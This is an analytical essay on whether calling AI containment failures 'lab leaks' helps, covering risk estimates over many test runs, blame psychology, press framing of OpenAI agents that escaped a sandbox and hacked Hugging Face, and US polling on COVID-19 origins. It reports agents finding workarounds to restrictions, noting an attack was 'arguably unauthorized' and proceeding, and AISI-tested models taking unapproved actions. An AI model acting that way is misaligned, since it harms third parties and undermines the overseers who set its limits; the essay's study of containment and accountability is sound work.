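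Manheim argues that pathogens attack a fairly well-defined target, the bodies of their hosts. Bodies change little, have evolved defences, and have been studied extensively. AI could do harm through computers, infrastructure, markets, courts and politics as well as through bodies, and few of these are robust. For accidental escapes, this difference affects only what happens afterwards. Anyone who pictures an AI escape as an outbreak may prepare for the wrong kind of damage. If anything, the difference gives developers a reason for stronger containment.

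Two commenters thought Manheim oversimplified biology. One pointed out that pathogens can also attack farms and ecosystems, and Manheim replied that animal and plant hosts follow much the same logic as human ones. The other doubted that immunity is well understood, since the answers to most practical questions depend on the circumstances, often on things that nobody yet knows. Manheim replied that immunologists at least have accepted ways to find out, such as laboratory tests followed by trials, whereas nobody can verify that an AI system is safe without deploying it. Sandbox tests are supposed to help with this problem, but the 2026 escapes happened during them.

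On limiting harm, Manheim contrasts the world's health systems, which he says receive roughly tens of trillions of dollars a year, with the few thousand people and perhaps tens of millions of dollars devoted to managing AI risk. The first figure must include much ordinary medical care, and the second is probably out of date, since he wrote when the EU's AI Act was new. He also mentions the international ban on biological weapons, which concerns deliberate attacks and has little to do with accidents. His most relevant point is that decades of effort have greatly reduced the rate of laboratory accidents. This supports the lab-leak comparison because it suggests there are working methods to copy.

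Manheim's points about standards apply most directly to escapes. Biology has mandatory disease reporting, known bodies that receive the reports, and safety standards that he considers largely effective when people follow them, although he concedes that they often don't. In AI he found no agreement on what a company should report and no body to report to. This difference reflects what governments have done so far and could change. Gold made the comparison because of this difference. The comparison would be misleading only if someone used it to suggest that AI developers already work under rules like those for virologists.

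Manheim remarks in passing that researchers who handle pathogens generally accept safety rules because the rules also protect them, which may matter more than any of the points above. Laboratory staff are usually the first people a leak infects, as in Beijing in 2004. When OpenAI's agents escaped, they attacked OpenAI's own network too, but nobody running the tests was in physical danger. AI researchers therefore lack a strong personal reason to be careful. If a developer copied biosafety rules word for word, its staff might follow them less faithfully than laboratory staff do.

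The main reply came from a commenter called Steve, who argued that a difference between AI and biology matters only when someone's argument depends on it. He rejected the idea of adding up the similarities and subtracting the differences. As an example, he asked whether he and Manheim were more alike than unlike. Their hearts work in almost the same way, but their tastes in films may have nothing in common.

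Manheim conceded that a title calling the analogy "often" unhelpful would have been acceptable, but he maintained that people in practice use these comparisons carelessly. He did not object to a narrow claim, such as that COVID-19 taught us to intervene early against something that grows exponentially, but he strongly opposed general ones, such as that AI needs the same regulation as pathogens.

Steve has the better rule, and Manheim is probably right about how people behave. The two positions are easy to combine. The argument that OpenAI should have contained its agents and told outsiders sooner depends only on features that AI tests share with virus research. The claim that an escaped model can't be recalled assumes that the model spreads itself. That claim is false of the July attack, though it could be true of a model whose weights had leaked.

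### The risk over many tests

The formula for laboratory accidents, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, also works for AI tests if *p* is the chance that one run leads to an escape and *n* is the number of runs. A run is a single session in which a model gets a task in a controlled environment (Fortune, 2026). Nobody knows the value of *p*, so the table uses three hypothetical values.

| Runs | *p* = 1 in 100,000 | *p* = 1 in 1 million | *p* = 1 in 10 million |
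|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 63.2% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 63.2% | 9.5% |

A developer with a failure rate of one in 100,000 runs would more likely than not have an escape within 100,000 runs. To match the 0.2% yearly chance of an infection that Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated for a level 3 laboratory, a developer with 100,000 runs a year would need a failure rate of about one in 50 million.

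The closest thing to a real figure is about one affected run in 23,500, based on the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's counts from Anthropic's review. At that rate, 100,000 runs would almost certainly include an escape. But the rate is a poor estimate of *p* for future tests, because four of the six affected runs attempted the same badly designed task and all six depended on a connection that should not have been there.

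The formula has a deeper problem, which is that it treats runs as independent. OpenAI's agents shared one package server, so a single flaw was open to all of them, and they told each other about it. A slightly better model separates the chance *q* that the test environment has a usable flaw from the chance *r* that any one run finds the flaw if it exists. The chance of at least one escape is then

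*q* × (1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*)

Suppose that *q* is 5% and *r* is one in 1,000. Over 10,000 runs, the chance of at least one escape is about 5%, because if there is a flaw, some agent will almost certainly find it. The average rate per run is one in 20,000, and putting that into the simple formula gives 39%. The simple formula can therefore greatly exaggerate how often escapes happen when many runs share an environment. It also understates their size, because if there is a flaw, about ten runs would find it independently, before any of them told the others.

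On these assumptions, going from 10,000 runs to a million would add almost nothing to the risk, while halving *q* would halve it. This suggests that developers should focus more on checking the environment before a test than on limiting the number of runs. The values are invented, though, and *r* is unlikely to stay fixed. OpenAI found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the message board, so longer tests are probably riskier.

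AISI, a government body, reported that agents took unapproved actions in 10 of 122 runs. Using that rate as *p* instead would be a mistake, mainly because the agents already had internet access and did not need to break out. The result therefore doesn't measure how often a barrier fails. At most, it estimates how often an agent will misbehave when there is no barrier, and to get an escape rate one would have to multiply it by the chance of getting out. Without that step, the formula would give a 98.6% chance of an escape within 50 runs.

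Even as an estimate of misbehaviour, the figure does not generalise well. The runs covered only two hacking challenges, according to AISI's technical paper as Willison quotes it. The agents could also reuse what earlier agents had left behind, so the runs may not have been independent.

The models also varied widely around the 8% average. Of the seven that AISI tested, five took no unapproved actions, GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in one run, and Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine. If AISI had divided the runs evenly, each model would have had about 17, and Mythos 5 would have misbehaved in roughly half of its runs, far above the average.

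## Does the comparison put the blame on the developer?

Calling an AI accident a lab leak probably puts more blame on the developer than saying that a model "went rogue", but less than saying plainly what the developer did. Psychologists have a good account of how people assign blame for harm that nobody intended, and experiments show that small changes in wording can shift that blame. This evidence is indirect, because the best of those experiments were about a restaurant fire, a traffic crash and a torn costume rather than AI accidents.

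### Nobody blames a virus

After Janet Parker caught smallpox in Birmingham, investigators asked how the laboratory had kept the virus and how it had reached her. They had no reason to ask about the virus's intentions. If an AI model is like a virus, the same questions apply to its developer, including who made the model, who kept it, and how carefully. Without the comparison, people may be tempted to blame the model itself. OpenAI's agents wrote about their plans in English, and one of them called the attack on Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized" before going ahead. A person who did that would deserve a good deal of blame, but someone who thinks of the agents as microbes will look for a person to blame instead.

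The words that come with the comparison can also take blame off the developer. Many people hear "accident" as meaning that nobody was at fault. "Leak" is not much better, because a pipe can leak without anybody doing anything. A "lab" is a place, so "there was a lab leak" doesn't mention any person or company. "Escape" may be worse, since it makes the model the one that acted. Readers know that a virus escapes only figuratively, but they may take the word literally for an AI agent. In OpenAI's case they would be partly right, because the agents did look for a way out.

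In *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger objects to sorting the risks of an AI catastrophe into accident and misuse. A developer may know that a system is dangerous and run it anyway, perhaps because a competitor would otherwise get ahead. This isn't misuse, since the developer wants no harm, but "accident" is too kind a word for a risk someone took knowingly. People who use only these two categories will probably call this an accident and look for a technical fix. Krueger's objection is close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument about structural causes, but he puts more emphasis on recklessness.

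Krueger's objection applies to some of what OpenAI did. "Accident" is a fair word for the break-in at Hugging Face, which nobody at OpenAI wanted, but a poor one for the decision of 27 June, when staff let the run continue even though they knew that agents were using the package server to get into the network. But the word may do less harm than Krueger fears, since people readily blame drunk drivers for crashes they didn't intend.

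### How people judge unintended harm

The fullest account of how people do this comes from three psychologists, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*. They argue that people work through a series of questions, in which each answer decides what they ask next:

1. Did something happen that breaks a norm?
2. Did somebody cause it?
3. Did that person or group do it intentionally?
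4. If so, did they have reasons that justify it?
5. If not, should they have prevented it, and could they have?

When people find that no one caused an event, they may be angry or sad, but they have nobody to blame. Blame also requires a cause that is able to understand a norm and change its behaviour to follow it, which is why people excuse infants. A virus can do neither. An AI model that writes "unauthorized" and carries on is a harder case, and people could reasonably disagree about it.

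If people think a harm was intentional, how much they blame the person depends on the person's reasons. If they think it was unintended, they consider whether the person had a duty to prevent it, often because of their role, and then whether the person could have foreseen and prevented it. People can therefore heavily blame someone who had no bad intention, so calling an event an "accident" should not by itself clear a developer of blame.

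The evidence is better for some steps than for others. Many studies have found that people blame someone more for intentional harm, and children understand this from about the age of five. There is also good evidence that blame depends on whether the person could have prevented the harm. In one experiment that Malle and colleagues describe, people blamed a driver more for a freak accident when the story drew attention to a precaution the driver could have taken, putting on seat belts. There is much less evidence about duty, because most researchers write stories in which the duty is obvious, but one study found that people blame those higher up in an organisation more. When Malle and colleagues published the theory, the only tests of the whole sequence came from their own laboratory.

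The order of the questions is also disputed. In *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, Spellman replies that blame and causal reasoning may influence each other. If so, someone who already distrusts OpenAI will more readily see it as the cause, and then blame it more. Malle and colleagues allow for something like this, saying that people can skip steps when they already know or assume an answer.

According to Malle and colleagues, people also expect anyone who blames another in public to give grounds for it. They accept "it's just wrong" but not "he deserves blame, I can't tell you why." The lab-leak comparison gives no such grounds. It can lead people to ask what precautions the laboratory took, which somebody then has to find out.

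### The July attack, question by question

Nearly everyone agrees that breaking into a company's servers violates a norm, so the first open question about the July attack is who caused it. The agents ran the commands, but OpenAI had built them, set the task and provided the server through which they got out. Malle and colleagues expect people to go on to ask about intention even when someone had only a modest share in causing an event. OpenAI therefore can't defend itself by saying that the models did it, since it may have caused the attack too.

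OpenAI did not intend the break-in, but the agents chose and pursued their target, apparently without wanting to do damage. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out that the system was following instructions and had not set itself any high-level goal.

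Wording could make the most difference here. A reader who starts with the agents will follow the intentional path, ask about their reasons, find that they were trying to cheat on a test, and blame them, while one who starts with OpenAI will ask what the company should and could have done. The comparison with a virus makes the second path more likely, because a virus has no reasons to consider.

OpenAI also made some deliberate choices, which people may judge separately. According to J.B. Branch's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (2026), the company "intentionally" left off the safeguards meant to contain the system. It did so to find out how much the models could do, which is a respectable reason. A virologist who grows a dangerous strain to study it has a similar reason, but that reason justifies the work only if the containment is good enough.

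OpenAI clearly had a duty to prevent the attack, because it was running a dangerous test next to other people's computers and no one else was in a position to contain it. Its own policies may have created a stricter duty. AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models might have crossed into a risk category for which those policies were supposed to require a temporary pause in development. But the experts were speaking after the attack, and OpenAI may not have known beforehand how capable the models were. The alert of 27 June is better evidence of a stricter duty, because OpenAI's staff knew about the risk from that date, and Malle and colleagues note that knowing about a risk can create an obligation to take special care.

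OpenAI could have foreseen that the agents would find some way out, since they had already found one. It could hardly have foreseen the exact route, because the agents used a previously unknown flaw in the package server. It could also have expected them to do harm once they were out. Alexander Barry of the research organisation Epoch AI wrote in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that expert assessments and hacking benchmarks had led Epoch to expect that the leading models could carry out such an attack. He wrote this after the attack, when it was bound to look more predictable, although the benchmarks came before it.

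OpenAI could also have stopped it by ending the June run, or by keeping its hacking tests closed until it had a safer way to supply software packages. Daniel Alabi, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, thought the mistake was relying on one assessment of the model's intent at the start of the test (Ramesh, 2026, in *When the sandbox won't hold*). In his view, a long task can create new risks as it goes on, so each new tool or ability should prompt a fresh decision about whether to continue.

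By these standards OpenAI deserves a good deal of blame, though less than if it had meant to attack Hugging Face. This judgment depends on the dates and hardly at all on calling the event a leak. A reader who knew only that there had been an "AI lab leak" could address only the question of duty.

### What changes of wording can do

*How much for a transitive?*, published by Fausey and Boroditsky in 2010, reports the best-known experiments on wording and blame. The experiments compared sentences in which a person does something ("she toppled the candle") with sentences in which it happens ("the candle toppled"). In the first two, participants read about a Mrs Smith who accidentally starts a restaurant fire that causes $1,500 of damage. The last used a real event, the 2004 Super Bowl show in which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast. Half the participants read that he "tore part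 of the bodice" and the rest that "part of the bodice tore".

| Experiment | What people judged | "She toppled the candle" | "The candle toppled" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire, 236 students | Blame, from 1 to 7 | 4.83 | 4.01 |
| Fire, 236 students | What Mrs Smith should pay | $935 | $689 |
| Fire, 179 students who also saw a panel's verdict | What Mrs Smith should pay | $731 | $578 |
| Super Bowl, 589 people online | Timberlake's share of the blame | 38.8% | 30.5% |
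| Super Bowl, 589 people online | Share put down to chance | 33.9% | 42.9% |
| Super Bowl, 589 people online | Timberlake's fine | $88,818 | $57,989 |

These are moderate effects. If you picked one reader at random from each group in the first experiment, the one who had read "she toppled the candle" would blame Mrs Smith more roughly 65% of the time. In the second experiment, students also read how much an independent panel blamed Mrs Smith, on a scale from 0 to 8, and the panel's rating mattered more than the wording. Raising the rating from 1 to 7 added about $549 to what students thought she should pay, while the change of wording added $153.

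The Super Bowl experiment is the most relevant to a famous AI accident, because nearly all the participants already knew the story. Some also watched the video just before or after reading about it. The wording made about the same difference in each case, so people who know what happened still seem to be influenced by the wording.

The results have held up fairly well in English. *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame* (Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić, 2022) repeated the two fire experiments with a large American sample and got the original results. With Croatian students, it found a smaller effect on blame and none on the financial penalty. A later Croatian thesis, Posavec's *The role of linguistic agentivity in the attribution of blame*, tested several accident stories and found that the wording changed blame in only some of them and the penalty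 in none. The effect may therefore depend on the language and the story, which is a reason for caution about applying it to AI.

If the effect does carry over, "A model leaked from the lab" should put less blame on the developer than "OpenAI let a model out", because nobody in the first sentence does anything, as in "the candle toppled". The experiments also gave readers only Mrs Smith or bad luck to blame, whereas readers of an AI story can blame the agent.

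An experiment on traffic crashes comes closer to this three-way choice. Goddard and colleagues (2019) gave 999 people one of three versions of a news report about a driver who hit a pedestrian. One version focused on the pedestrian, another focused on the driver, and the third added background about similar crashes. When the report focused on the driver, readers blamed the pedestrian less and the driver more. The added background made them more inclined to look beyond the two people involved.

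Traffic reports often leave out the driver by saying that a car hit someone, and reports that "an AI" hacked a company leave out the developer in much the same way. The crash experiment therefore gives some reason to think that naming the developer would increase the blame it gets. The parallel is imperfect because a driver steers the car at the moment of the crash, and no one at OpenAI was steering the agents. The background version also suggests that a journalist who mentioned similar incidents at Anthropic and AISI might make readers think about how the whole industry runs its tests.

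Joo (2024) ran three studies of blame for harm done directly by AI, using stories based on real events. The first measured how much of a mind people saw in the AI, and the other two tried to change that perception. People blamed an AI more when they saw more of a mind in it, and Joo warned that companies could use AI as a scapegoat. Joo did not test either description, but presumably saying a model "went rogue" makes people see more of a mind in it and comparing it to a virus makes them see less.

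People can blame the AI more without blaming the company less. They can think, for example, that a burglar is entirely to blame for a theft and that the guard who fell asleep is too. The blame question in the Super Bowl experiment could not show this, because participants had to divide 100% between Timberlake, Jackson and chance. The fines did not have to add up to a fixed total, and the wording changed Timberlake's fine but not those for Jackson or the broadcaster, CBS. An experiment on the phrase "AI lab leak" should therefore ask about the model and the developer separately.

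### One headline, rewritten

In TechCentral.ie's headline, *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026), the models are the subject of both verbs, and OpenAI is named only to identify the models. The table shows three rewrites of the headline. Its last column is a guess based on the experiments above and the theory of blame.

| Headline | Who acts | Where the blame probably goes |
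|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI breaks out of test and hacks Hugging Face | The AI | Mostly to the AI, since readers will wonder why it did this |
| AI lab leak at OpenAI hits Hugging Face | Nobody | To OpenAI if readers ask who kept the AI; otherwise to bad luck |
| OpenAI fails to contain AI models that hacked Hugging Face | OpenAI, then the models | Mostly to OpenAI, with some for the models |

The last version is the most informative. Readers learn from it that the company had a duty and failed in it, and they can still see what the models did. It is also about as short as the others, so a journalist could use it without adding much length. The lab-leak version improves on "rogue AI" mainly for readers who stop to think about what a laboratory is supposed to do.

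Some writers called the event an accident but still described it as something OpenAI did. Barry wrote in a title that the company "accidentally hacked" Hugging Face, and Willison (2026) used a similar phrase in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, the day after OpenAI's announcement. Both phrases imply that OpenAI caused the attack without intending to. In August, the Institute for Law & AI and a Washington think tank held an event on "AI Agent Containment Failures" (LawAI (2026)). That phrase doesn't name anyone, but it does imply that someone was supposed to keep the containment working.

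### Did the models go rogue?

The argument over wording began with OpenAI's statement in July. Hendrix (2026), in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*, writes that many observers thought OpenAI was trying to shift the blame from its executives and engineers to its AI by calling the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident". The statement also described the models as "hyperfocused" and "going to extreme lengths", words that Saunders, in *AIPolitics 25*, called a small masterpiece of corporate understatement. OpenAI later wrote that it had not enabled internet access in many of its training environments, but that the agents found workarounds "despite these restrictions". All of this may be true, but the wording presents the agents as breaking rules the company had set.

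Security specialists were quick to blame the containment rather than the model. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits told TechCrunch that the incident was "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Jake Williams of IANS Research said that what one person calls an escaped model, another would call an admission that the sandbox was built wrong. Both remarks appear in the most thorough criticism of the "rogue" story, *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* (Klonick, 2026), which the law professor Kate Klonick wrote for Lawfare.

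Klonick describes three explanations that people gave for the attack. Enthusiasts said it happened because OpenAI's models were so good. People worried about human extinction agreed, but said this was bad. Others said it happened because OpenAI was bad at its job. Klonick prefers the last explanation. She thinks the first two suit the company, because apologizing for a model too clever to contain also advertises the model. She borrows the historian Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about itself. She does not accuse OpenAI of staging the attack.

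The suspicion that OpenAI's statement was advertising has some precedent. In 2019 OpenAI announced that its language model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, and later that year Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company. *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the computer scientist John Thickstun, who described this as an early example of a pattern in which companies proclaim that their models are dangerous and investors hear that they are powerful. This may explain the tone of OpenAI's statement, but it doesn't show that the statement was false, and the victim's own records confirm the main facts.

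Klonick is mainly concerned about the laws that the comparison would lead to. She argues that lawmakers who picture a machine too powerful to control will want a kill switch, even though the attack revealed that a company had disabled its safeguards and exposed a third party to harm with no outside oversight. She would prefer mandatory incident reports, independent audits of containment, security standards for internal tests, and liability rules. She also fears that a bad law would be hard to replace, like the rules that put cookie notices on websites.

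She is right about the priorities, but she overstates the contrast. By her own description, the AI Kill Switch Act would also require large developers to report safety incidents, which is the first item on her list. Her closing claim that the models got out because "someone left the door open" is also truer of Anthropic, which had left an internet connection on. OpenAI had closed one route on 6 July, and the agents found another within two days. OpenAI's mistake was to keep testing with the same containment after it knew the agents were trying to get past it.

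Kamal Ahmed, an editor at Fortune, made a broader complaint about language in August (Ahmed (2026), in *‘Going rogue’*). He objected to "going rogue", to "escape", which makes models sound like prisoners, and to "hallucinate", which the industry uses when a model gives a wrong answer. He argued that if people believe AI agents act on their own, human responsibility fades, which is convenient for the companies. He quoted the AI researcher Kate Crawford, who speaks of "accountability laundering", in which the designer, deployer, business customer and user can each say that it isn't yet clear who is responsible.

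Ahmed also quoted the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who said that in Anthropic's case the agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". This is an overstatement, because nobody had told Claude Opus 4.7 to carry on once it had recognised that its target was real, although Anthropic's wrong instructions made the mistake much more likely.

Other critics listed the decisions that people had made. In The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (2026), Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies complained that such break-outs are often described as something that happened to the company. She wrote that somebody had turned down the safety limits, designed the testing room, and given the agents a tool that could reach the internet. *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026), a September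 report by the conservative site Townhall on an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, concluded that the problem was human judgement and that AI remains a tool. It also claimed that engineers had watched the model exploit weaknesses and let the experiment continue to see what the model could do. This is roughly right about the alert in June but wrong about the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI did not connect with its own agents until a week after the attack had ended.

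The reply to these critics is that the models' conduct matters too. In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the episode a colossal failure of supervision and procedure "on top of the misalignment", meaning that the model had also failed to behave as its developer intended. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) thought that OpenAI had turned a major security failure into publicity, but also that the danger was real and general, because modern models, like the genies of folklore, grant wishes in ways that nobody wanted. *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do*, an opinion piece on the progressive site Common Dreams, stressed that the agents knew the attack was outside their task.

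The best evidence for this reply comes from AISI's tests, in which Mythos 5 misbehaved repeatedly and most of the other models never did. The tester's carelessness can't explain that difference, because it was much the same for every model. Higgins (2026) says in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that OpenAI's agents were following a logical path because nobody had restricted them properly. That is only partly right, because other models might not have followed that path.

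But a developer makes its models, so a model's bad conduct hardly excuses the developer. OpenAI's training had encouraged some of the behaviour that led to the attack. The comparison with biology fits this better than the "rogue" story does. If a laboratory altered a virus so that it spread more easily, and the virus then got out, people would blame the laboratory for both the alteration and the leak.

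## How divided are people over the origin of COVID-19?

Americans are divided over where COVID-19 came from, but only partly along party lines. Most Republicans believe the virus came from a Chinese laboratory. Many Democrats agree, and many others in the party are unsure. Most virologists who study the question favour an animal origin, though the evidence so far doesn't settle it.

### The evidence for each explanation

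Both explanations begin in Wuhan, the Chinese city where the first known cases appeared. One is that the virus passed from wild animals to people at a market there. The other is that it got out of the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a laboratory that worked on bat coronaviruses.

The main evidence for the market comes from three studies, summarised in KIOS's *Animal spillover?*, an NPR report of July 2026. In two of them, published in 2022, researchers mapped the earliest known cases and found that they centred on the market. They argued that if the outbreak had started at the institute, the cases would have spread out from there. In the third, published in 2024, researchers found that the virus, animals able to catch it, and people had been together in one part of the market. Michael Worobey, who worked on all three, estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that the virus came from a laboratory and the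 first cluster was at the market by coincidence. Angela Rasmussen, who wrote the satire about AI companies and bioweapons, co-wrote the 2024 study, so she is a party to the dispute over COVID-19.

The main weakness in this case is the missing intermediate host, the animal that would have carried the virus from bats to people. Nobody has found an infected animal from the market, and Worobey accepts that nobody has found a related virus in such a host. Supporters of the laboratory explanation add that the researchers had to rely on incomplete data from the Chinese government. This also weakens Worobey's figure, which depends on the quality of the list of early cases. If officials looked for cases mainly around the market, a cluster there would be much less surprising.

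The case for a laboratory origin is more circumstantial, resting on where the institute is, what it studied and what China has withheld. Republican Senator Rand Paul also points to the virus's genes, calling one feature a "smoking gun" because it matches a 2018 research proposal (Gungor, 2026, *Anthony Fauci repeatedly invokes Fifth Amendment at contentious COVID-19 US Senate hearing*). But by his own account the proposal failed because it was too dangerous, so he would still need to show that somebody did the work.

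The fairest short summary of the evidence probably comes from the World Health Organization's advisory group, which reported in June 2025 after three years of work. Its 27 members concluded that the available evidence favoured an animal origin, either directly from bats or through another species. They wrote that they had not received much of the information needed to assess a laboratory leak, and that the question would stay unresolved until they received it.

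US intelligence agencies are more evenly split. *The Lab-Leak Memos* (Hart, 2026) quotes an intelligence memo of 17 January 2025 in which the CIA joined the FBI and the Department of Energy in thinking a research accident more likely. The FBI held this view with moderate confidence and the other two with low confidence. Four other agencies, which the memo does not name, and the National Intelligence Council still thought contact with an animal was more likely. The memo dates from three days before Donald Trump returned to office, so his appointees can't have caused the CIA's change of mind.

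Hart, who believes the virus came from a laboratory, stresses that every agency known to have changed its mind has moved towards that view. This is some evidence for a leak, but the agencies did not make separate discoveries. In an earlier memo that Hart also quotes, the Department of Energy said that it relied on other agencies to collect evidence. It also said that information showing a Chinese laboratory had held the virus, or a close relative, would be a significant point in favour of a leak. No such information has become public. The Chinese government controls the records and has a strong interest in the answer, as the Soviet government did after the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak.

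### How the question became partisan

In mid-March 2020, 37% of Republicans and 21% of Democrats thought somebody had made the virus in a laboratory, according to Pew Research Center's *Nearly three-in-ten Americans believe COVID-19 was made in a lab* (2020). A month later, the parties still agreed about Anthony Fauci, who became the public face of the government's response. About eight in ten Americans trusted him for reliable information, with similar shares in each party, according to polls by the health research organisation KFF cited in Political Wire's *The Evolving Perceptions of Dr. Anthony Fauci* (2026).

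Trump began saying in April 2020 that the virus came from a Chinese laboratory, though YouGov (2021) notes that he gave no evidence. When YouGov first polled on this in May, 72% of Republicans and 33% of Democrats agreed with him. That 39-point gap was more than twice the gap in Pew's March poll. Some of the increase comes from the wording, because Pew asked whether the virus was made in a laboratory and YouGov asked whether it came from one. But Trump's taking a side in an election year probably widened the gap too.

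Democrats became more open to the lab-leak idea in May 2021, when President Joe Biden ordered the intelligence agencies to investigate. The share of Republicans who trusted Fauci fell to a quarter within two years of the start of the pandemic. People on both sides faced threats. Robert Redfield, a former CDC director who favoured the laboratory explanation, said other scientists had sent him death threats, according to The Week's *Poll*. Fauci sought security protection after receiving death threats, as AP's *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing* (2026) reports.

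After Trump returned to office, the US government adopted the laboratory explanation. In April 2025 his administration took down some official websites about COVID-19 and put up a page called "LAB LEAK: The True Origins of COVID-19". The page accused the Biden administration of demonizing the theory, according to Mahoning Matters' *Do you trust what government says on COVID origins?*. Chinese officials responded that the virus could have come from the United States.

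The dispute grew more heated in the summer of 2026. On 18 June, her last day as director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard released documents and alleged that Fauci had lied to Congress. NDTV Profit's *Gabbard Drops Bombshell, Claims Fauci Funded Wuhan Research Where COVID Originated* (2026) reports that her office also cited whistleblowers who said analysts had suffered retaliation for supporting the laboratory explanation. Çebi Demir's *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress* (2026) notes that nobody had independently verified the documents. Fauci had called similar accusations "preposterous" in 2024. In July, a White House order restricted federal funding for gain-of-function research.

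Later that month Paul published more than 1,000 pages of Fauci's private diary and said that Fauci had told the country something different from what he wrote privately, according to KIOS's *Anthony Fauci invokes Fifth Amendment in Rand Paul Senate hearing* (2026). Paul had also subpoenaed Fauci to appear before his Senate committee. The hearing was on 29 July, eight days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. *Fauci Pleads the Fifth at Senate Hearing on COVID* (Popli, 2026) reports that Fauci stopped answering within minutes, saying that Paul wanted to have him prosecuted. Fauci declined to answer more than 100 questions. According to Reuters' *Fauci invokes Fifth Amendment at Rand Paul-led US Senate COVID hearing* (2026), these included a question from the Republican senator Josh Hawley about the colour of Fauci's tie.

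On 6 August the committee voted 8–5 to hold Fauci in contempt of Congress (Reed, 2026, *GOP vs. Fauci*). The vote followed party lines, and Paul took the referral to the Justice Department himself that day instead of asking the full Senate to vote (Medical Economics, 2026).

By then the political fight was about much more than the virus's origin. Republican senators also questioned Fauci about vaccine injuries, the drug ivermectin and the harm they blamed on pandemic policies. On the origin itself, he has said that an animal source and a laboratory accident are both plausible, and that the evidence leans towards animals without being conclusive, which is close to what the World Health Organization's group concluded. People who argue about "the lab leak" in the United States may therefore be arguing about lockdowns, vaccines or Fauci's honesty as much as about where the virus came from.

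The hearing may have hurt Fauci's reputation a little. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 50% of Americans were confident in him as a source of health information in August, down from 55% in April, after more than a year with no significant change. The August survey began six days after the hearing, but Gabbard's release also fell between the two surveys, so the hearing may not be the reason for the drop. Confidence in Fauci is a poor measure of what people believe about the virus.

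### The polls since 2020

YouGov has asked repeatedly whether the virus came from a Chinese laboratory, so its polls are the best guide to how opinion has changed. In March 2025, YouGov (2025) asked people to set aside whether the virus "was created or naturally mutated" and say whether it was "true or false that a laboratory in China was the origin of the virus". The earlier polls appear to have used the same question or a very similar one. The table combines the answers "definitely true" and "probably true". The 2023 figures come from YouGov (2023), which also gives totals of 54% for 2020 and 59% for 2021, slightly higher than those YouGov published at the time.

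Other pollsters put the question differently. The Milsource's *nearly 30% of Americans believe the coronavirus was created in a lab* (2020) reports that Pew offered several answers, including "Came about naturally" and "Was developed intentionally in a lab". Hot Air's *Poll* (2021) reports on an early June 2021 survey that compared belief in a laboratory accident with belief in natural spread from animals. Later that month, a poll for Politico and Harvard asked whether the virus came from "A laboratory leak in China", according to Townhall's *Poll Finds Majority of Democrats Believe Wuhan Coronavirus Came from Wuhan Laboratory* (2021).

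| Date | Pollster or report | Question or answer | All | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–16 March 2020 | Pew Research Center | "do you think it is most likely the current strain of the coronavirus…" (made in a lab, intentionally or by accident) | 29% | 21% | 37% | 16 |
| May 2020 | YouGov | A laboratory in China was the origin | 49% | 33% | 72% | 39 |
| 29 May–1 June 2021 | YouGov | As above | 58% | 43% | 77% | 34 |
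| 4–7 June 2021 | Survey reported by Hot Air | Began with a laboratory accident | 46% | 32% | 70% | 38 |
| 22–27 June 2021 | Politico–Harvard, reported by The Week | "A laboratory leak in China" | 52% | 52% | 59% | 7 |
| 4–7 March 2023 | YouGov | A laboratory in China was the origin | 66% | 53% | 85% | 32 |
| 3–5 March 2025 | YouGov | "true or false that a laboratory in China was the origin of the virus" | 61% | 47% | 79% | 32 |
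| 23–26 May 2025 | YouGov, reported by Mahoning Matters | A laboratory in China was the origin | 57% | 40% | 81% | 41 |

From 2020 to 2023, the share of people in YouGov's polls who believed in a laboratory origin rose by 17 points, but the gap between the parties shrank by seven points because belief grew faster among Democrats than Republicans. The gap then widened again as the share of Democrats who believed it fell from 53% to 40%, while the share of Republicans hardly changed.

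The gap may not have widened between March and May 2025. YouGov gives a margin of error of 3.8 points for its whole March sample, but each party makes up only about a third of that sample, and the gap combines the errors for both parties. The margin on the March gap is roughly nine points, which is as large as the apparent change. A safer conclusion is that the gap has been between 30 and 40 points for most of the period. None of these polls was taken after the 2026 hearing, so they can't show whether it made any difference.

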